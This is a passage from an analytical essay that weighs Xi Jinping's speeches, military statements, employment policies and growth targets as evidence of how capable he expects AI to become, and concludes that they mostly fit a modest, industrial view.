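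These essays are weak evidence of what Xi privately thinks. Officers in every large army write speculative articles, partly to get noticed and partly because it is their job to imagine the worst. Xi's staff can read them and choose which ideas to use.

Xi's military speeches seem to have taken very little from officers' writing on AI. His public texts mention unmanned forces and intelligent warfare but not the idea of a singularity, although officers had been writing about it for years before the 2022 report. We can't tell whether Xi rejected the idea, never came across it, or thought it unsuitable for a speech.

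Even the officers' prediction doesn't require AGI. A computer can make decisions faster than people without being more intelligent than they are. For decades, warships have had guns that can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down without waiting for an order, because a sailor would be too slow, but these guns can't do anything else.

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the White House, they also stressed that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently and responsibly. The Chinese summary made the same points. It was the first time the two countries had made such a statement together.

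The statement shows that Xi would not trust a machine with this decision, or at least that he was willing to say so publicly alongside an American president. This is unsurprising, since Xi chairs the Central Military Commission and the 2022 report calls for strengthening the system that gives its chairman ultimate responsibility (军委主席负责制). If a computer could launch China's missiles, he would have given away his most important power, which he would be just as unwilling to give to a brilliant general.

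People also have good reason to keep machines out of nuclear decisions when the machines are unsophisticated. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as rocket launches. The system was not intelligent, and it was dangerous because it made an error that a person had to catch.

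The Lima statement is almost no evidence about how capable Xi expects AI to become. He would agree to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons if he thinks AI will remain unreliable and need checking, but also if he thinks it will surpass people and be even more dangerous to put in charge. Governments might be tempted to let AI decide just because it is fast, since a missile can arrive within half an hour, so excluding it doesn't show that anyone expects it to decide well. The Americans had also adopted the principle for their own weapons before the meeting, so the idea need not have started with Xi.

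The statement is also narrow. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the information behind that decision. An AI system could sort the radar data, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a response, and Xi would still formally make the decision himself, with perhaps ten minutes to question its conclusion. The statement also doesn't cover conventional weapons, an area where he had been asking for unmanned, intelligent forces since 2022.

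### The AI these plans need

Xi's most specific request is for unmanned, intelligent forces, and simple versions have existed for decades. In the 1990s China bought the Harpy from Israel, a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. It picks its own target after launch, with far less computing power than a modern phone. Newer drones can recognise vehicles, fly in groups and keep operating when the enemy jams their radio links. If China had enough of them, it would need fewer pilots and infantrymen, which is step 2 of the scale applied to soldiers.

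The parts about command and networks don't require more capable AI than that either. Software that combines thousands of sensor reports and suggests where to send a missile would give an army a large advantage, even if it couldn't hold a conversation or do physics. It might even beat experienced staff officers at planning, as a chess program beats a grandmaster, and still have no general intelligence. So even if Xi someday said that machines would plan better than his generals, that alone would not put him on step 3.

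Xi continues to ask for skilled personnel in his speeches. The 2022 report includes a system for training new types of military personnel, and in March 2026 he wanted specialists in joint operations, new combat forces and high-level strategic management. A machine as capable as a human strategist could do these jobs, but an army can't leave them unfilled until one exists, so his requests are mainly evidence of what he expects over the next ten years or so.

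Taken alone, Xi's military speeches fit the industrial reading better. He treats AI as one of several technologies that will make the army faster, better informed and less dependent on soldiers in dangerous places. But he has more reason to hide his views on this subject than on any other. If he believed that AGI would decide the next war, he wouldn't want Washington to read it in a speech, since the Americans might respond by tightening chip controls or speeding up their own programmes.

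In the earlier hypothetical example of silence, the analyst's estimate fell from 20% to about 17%. That assumed an 80% chance that Xi would leave superhuman AI out of his military speeches if he expected it. If the chance were 90%, the estimate would fall only to about 19%.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation for Xi's silence about how capable AI will become than it would be for silence about a project's name, its budget or the date when a weapon will be ready. A general belief about the future of war is harder to hide from an army of about two million people who are supposed to prepare for it, and officers' essays show that the censors did not forbid the subject. Xi could have told the delegation, without revealing any designs, that machines would one day command better than people. Of the three speeches, only the one from 2024 is known to include an order about AI projects, and according to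 the readout, the order was to coordinate them better.

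## Jobs and social stability

Xi can hide his expectations about military AI from foreigners, but he could hardly prepare the country for mass unemployment in secret. Most Chinese families live on wages, and contributions from those wages fund much of the pension and health insurance systems. A leader who expected machines to replace most workers within ten or fifteen years would need another way of getting money to several hundred million people, and would have to start building it early. So if Xi expects this, there should be some sign of it in his remarks, or at least in his orders.

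If Xi isn't preparing for step 2 (systems that replace much human work), he probably doesn't expect step 3 or step 4 soon either. AGI could do most office work, so a leader who expected it soon would also have to expect heavy job losses.

Whatever Xi expects, he has a reason not to predict that AI will take most people's jobs, because saying so might cause the unrest he is trying to avoid. Youth unemployment was above 15% early in 2026, and protests over wages had reached their highest level since at least 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Xi's AI ambitions collide with China's fragile employment market*, which cites the research group Freedom House for the protests. People who fear for their jobs also save more and spend less, and Xi wants them to spend more.

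What Xi has told the state to do about jobs is better evidence of his expectations for AI than how worried he sounds, because orders are harder to hide than opinions. Paying pensions out of taxes on companies, for instance, would need new laws, new budgets and thousands of officials.

### What Xi has said about technology and work

At the 2018 study session on AI, Xi said the technology would help people's livelihoods and create "more intelligent work styles and lifestyles", in DigiChina's translation of the readout. The readout does not mention lost jobs, but in the fuller text of the speech he warned that AI may change the structure of employment. In a letter six weeks earlier, he had listed employment among AI's "new issues".

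"The structure of employment" (就业结构) is a mild phrase that Chinese officials use for how workers are divided among farming, industry and services. That division had been changing for forty years as farmers moved to the cities. Xi could give this warning even if he expected AI to reach only step 1 of the scale.

He was blunter in 2021, in an essay on "common prosperity", his programme for narrowing the gap between rich and poor. Without naming AI, he wrote that the new technological revolution was having a profound effect on jobs and incomes, "including some negative effects" (包括一些负面影响) that needed a response. According to Xinhua's summary, he called for stronger redistribution through taxes, social insurance and transfers. But he also warned in the essay against "welfarism" that supports idlers, even when China is richer. It would be strange for him to rule out generous welfare in a richer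 China if he expected most people there to have no work.

### The employment session of May 2024

Xi made his fullest remarks on jobs at a Politburo session on 27 May 2024, eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. Mo Rong, who directs a state research academy on labour and social security, gave the lecture. *Qiushi* published the main part of Xi's speech about five months later, and its English edition then published it as *Advancing High-Quality and Full Employment* (Xi, 2025).

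Xi doesn't name AI in it, in either the Chinese text or the translation. His closest reference is to the "digital transformation of the economy" (经济数字化转型), which comes last in a list of trends that are having a growing effect on employment, after falling birth rates, ageing and the uneven movement of population between regions.

Press coverage, however, could easily give the impression that Xi brought up AI at the session. *Nation targets high-quality job opportunities* (Cheng, 2024), a China Daily report, opens with growth in "artificial intelligence, modern manufacturing and electronics" as a way to create good jobs, and then turns to the session.

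Xi said China's main employment problem was a mismatch between the workers it had and the workers it needed. Some industries could not fill vacancies while graduates could not find work. He told officials to start with the jobs nobody was doing (有活没人干) in order to help people without work (有人没活干). This suggests he did not think human labour was about to become unnecessary.

His proposals fit that diagnosis. He wanted new occupations, more vocational education, training throughout working life and university courses that match demand. He also wanted officials to assess how major policies and projects would affect employment. He told people not to expect rewards without working for them (不能不劳而获), an attitude also found in the 2021 essay.

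The speech is good evidence that in May 2024 Xi was not planning for AI to replace workers on a mass scale. We have most of what he said, the subject was jobs, and his listeners were the people who would have had to deal with it. The speech is weaker evidence of what he expected to happen in the 2040s, because he was describing the labour market of the time.

The readout, in CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes That Promoting High-Quality and Full Employment Constantly Enhances* (2024), omits the list of trends. Xinhua has thus twice left out Xi's remark that technology was affecting employment, in 2018 and 2024, so if a readout doesn't mention lost jobs, that is poor evidence that Xi didn't.

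### The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030

In October 2025 Xi, who had headed the group that drafted the Party's recommendations for the next Five-Year Plan, presented them to the Central Committee. His *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party* (Xi, 2025) doesn't mention AI and mentions employment once, in a list with schools, pensions, housing and health. The explanation covers only the main points of the recommendations, so a subject it leaves out can still be important in the plan. But Xi evidently didn't think AI's effect on jobs was one of the things the Central Committee most needed to hear about.

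One goal he endorsed is that workers' pay should rise in line with labour productivity. If machines did most of the work, output per remaining worker would rise sharply, and under this goal so would the pay of the few people who still had jobs. The goal makes sense only if most people keep working. However, the Party had already adopted it by 2012, so Xi's drafters could have copied it without thinking about AI.

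### Nothing about lost jobs in 2026

Xi does not appear to have linked AI to job losses in any text published under his name in 2026. He came closest in his January speech at the Party School, where he said the AI revolution was giving rise to new ways of working. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he asked four questions about AI, none of them about work. He had mentioned employment in his 2018 letter to the same conference, when AI threatened far fewer jobs.

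Xi's November remarks to APEC's leaders, *Building an Asia-Pacific Community and Writing a New Chapter of the Asia-Pacific* (Xi, 2026), are a small example of how he separates AI from employment. Of the speech's four "pillars", AI comes under innovation, while employment and vocational skills come under development, next to healthy ageing and support for women and young people. If Xi saw AI as the main threat to jobs, he might have linked the two, if only to recommend training. But APEC has long had separate programmes for skills and digital technology, and his drafters may simply have followed them.

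### What ministries say

Officials below Xi have been much more direct. In January 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister for industry, called pressure on employment from AI "inevitable". In March the labour minister, Wang Xiaoping, acknowledged that AI was having a profound impact on jobs and said her ministry was working on ways to use it to create jobs and improve existing ones, according to The Straits Times' *As employment pressures grow, China turns to AI to create new jobs* (2026).

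The government's employment plan for 2026 to 2030 takes much of its language from Xi's 2024 speech, including the mismatch between workers and jobs and a slogan that no occupation is nobler than another. It also adds passages on AI. One calls for increasing AI's job-creating effect (就业创造效应) and for new kinds of work shared between people and machines. Another calls for a system to warn of and deal with risks to employment from the use of AI. The plan's minimum requirement is to avoid large-scale unemployment (不发生规模性失业风险).

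In October the General Office of the State Council issued guidelines on AI and employment. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists 18 tasks in six areas, including reducing job displacement, assessing the risks of adopting AI, helping people change jobs and extending social security to people in irregular work. The guidelines, which do not carry Xi's name, are the clearest official statement that some people will lose their jobs to AI.

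| Date | Text | Whose words | Effect on jobs | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Politburo speech on AI, fuller version | Xi | AI may change the structure of employment | Early preparation |
| October 2021 | Essay on common prosperity | Xi | Some negative effects of new technology | Taxes, social insurance, transfers |
| May 2024 | Politburo speech on employment | Xi | Digitalisation has a growing effect | New occupations, training, vocational education |
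| October 2025 | Explanation of the Five-Year Plan recommendations | Xi | None named | "High-quality full employment" |
| By June 2026 | Employment plan for 2026 to 2030 | Government | AI creates jobs and also puts some at risk | Training, monitoring, early warning |
| October 2026 | Guidelines on AI and employment | Government | Displacement | Retraining, social security, risk assessment |

Xi probably agrees with the two government texts, but labour ministry officials have to worry about unemployment whatever he expects from AI.

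These texts weaken the idea that Xi is silent because the subject is taboo. Scholars discuss it too. In *Impact analysis of artificial intelligence technology on employment and income in China*, published in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Lu and Gui (2025) warned that AI could cause structural unemployment and widen income gaps. Still, a warning from Xi would frighten many more people than one in an academic journal, so he could reasonably leave the subject to others.

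### The size of shock these remedies fit

Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that China recognised 72 new occupations in five years, including AI trainer, and another 11 in 2026. The 72 make up between 4% and 5% of the roughly 1,600 occupations in the official catalogue, which is a normal rate of change for an economy adopting a major new technology.

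A rough calculation shows how large a job loss such measures could handle. About 470 million people work in China's towns and cities. Suppose AI eliminated the jobs of 1% of them each year, an invented rate that equals 4.7 million people. The Straits Times cites a World Bank count of about 21 million net new jobs in China between 2020 and 2024, or a little over 4 million a year. At that pace, even this modest loss would cancel all job growth.

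In the late 1990s and early 2000s, China's state companies laid off more than 25 million workers, and the government responded with retraining, job centres and small cash allowances. The layoffs were painful, but most workers in the country kept their jobs, and private companies were growing fast enough to hire many of those who didn't. The 2026 measures would suit another shock of that size.

Measures such as retraining would not suit job losses of 10% a year. In the first year 47 million people would lose their jobs, and retraining would help them little if AI was also taking over the jobs they were training for. An existing legal protection would fail for the same reason. Chinese labour arbitrators ruled in 2025 that a company replacing a worker with AI must first try to retrain or reassign that worker, which it can do only while it has other work for people.

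Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Reuters that the Chinese population could not cope with the shock from automation without some kind of universal basic income (*China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs, rejuvenate economy*, The Indian Express). Xi has not proposed one. The October guidelines include adapting income distribution to advances in AI, which could grow into something larger, but Xinhua's summary gives no details.

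So the official remedies fit step 1, or the early part of step 2. This supports the industrial reading more strongly than Xi's silence does, because the state is carrying these remedies out. There are two ways to dispute this conclusion.

The government may be putting off preparations for job losses. Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, thinks that spreading AI is a higher priority for now, and that the optimistic tone leaves officials room to respond if things get worse. Xi could therefore favor training courses in the late 2020s even if he expected mass displacement in 2040.

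China is also running short of workers. About 300 million people are due to retire in the next decade, out of a workforce of roughly 730 million. Young people will replace many of them, but the workforce will still shrink. In January, Xi told officials to keep both the AI revolution and the falling population in mind. He could expect machines to take over much of the work people do now and see this mainly as a solution to the labor shortage. That explains his calm about a moderate step 2, but it doesn't explain calm about AGI, which would take young people's jobs as well as fill those left by retirees.

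### The growth goal for 2035

A leader who expects machines to do most work should also expect the economy to grow much faster, since a country could then add workers by building machines. In 2020 Xi presented the recommendations for the previous Five-Year Plan, which also set goals for 2035 and were drafted by a group he headed. He said it was entirely possible for China to double its economy or its income per person by 2035.

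Doubling in fifteen years requires growth of about 4.7% a year. Growth was somewhat faster in the first five years, so roughly 4.5% a year would now be enough. The table compares this with two other rates.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 15 | Xi's 2020 statement about 2035 |
| 10% | 7.3 | Roughly China's average from 1980 to 2010 |
| 20% | 3.8 | A rate some researchers think possible if machines can do nearly all work |

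The goal assumes ordinary growth, slower than China managed for thirty years without advanced AI. Xi set it before ChatGPT, but when he had a good opportunity to raise it in October 2025, he kept the benchmark that income per person should reach the level of a "mid-level developed country" by 2035. He said this required "an appropriate rate" (适当速度) of development, and also spoke of weak demand and mounting downward pressure on the economy. In March 2026 the government set a growth target of 4.5% to 5% for the year, which The Straits Times describes as the lowest since 1991. It also aimed for more than 12 million new urban jobs and unemployment of about 5.5%, the same targets as in the two previous years.

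Xi's goals are minimums, however, and a government that expects a boom has little reason to promise one. Missing a target is embarrassing, and high targets have encouraged Chinese local officials to borrow recklessly and invent statistics. The 2035 goal is also relative to the incomes of rich countries, so the same wording would fit much faster growth. If AI made every rich country grow at 20% a year, China would have to grow even faster to catch up with the middle of the group.

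Even so, in a speech that introduced the next five-year plan and looked ahead to the goals for 2035, he told the Central Committee to get people to spend more and gave no hint of a boom. If he had thought a great acceleration likely before 2035, he would have had reason to tell the committee to prepare for it, because a boom on that scale would need power stations, factories and a new way of sharing out income.
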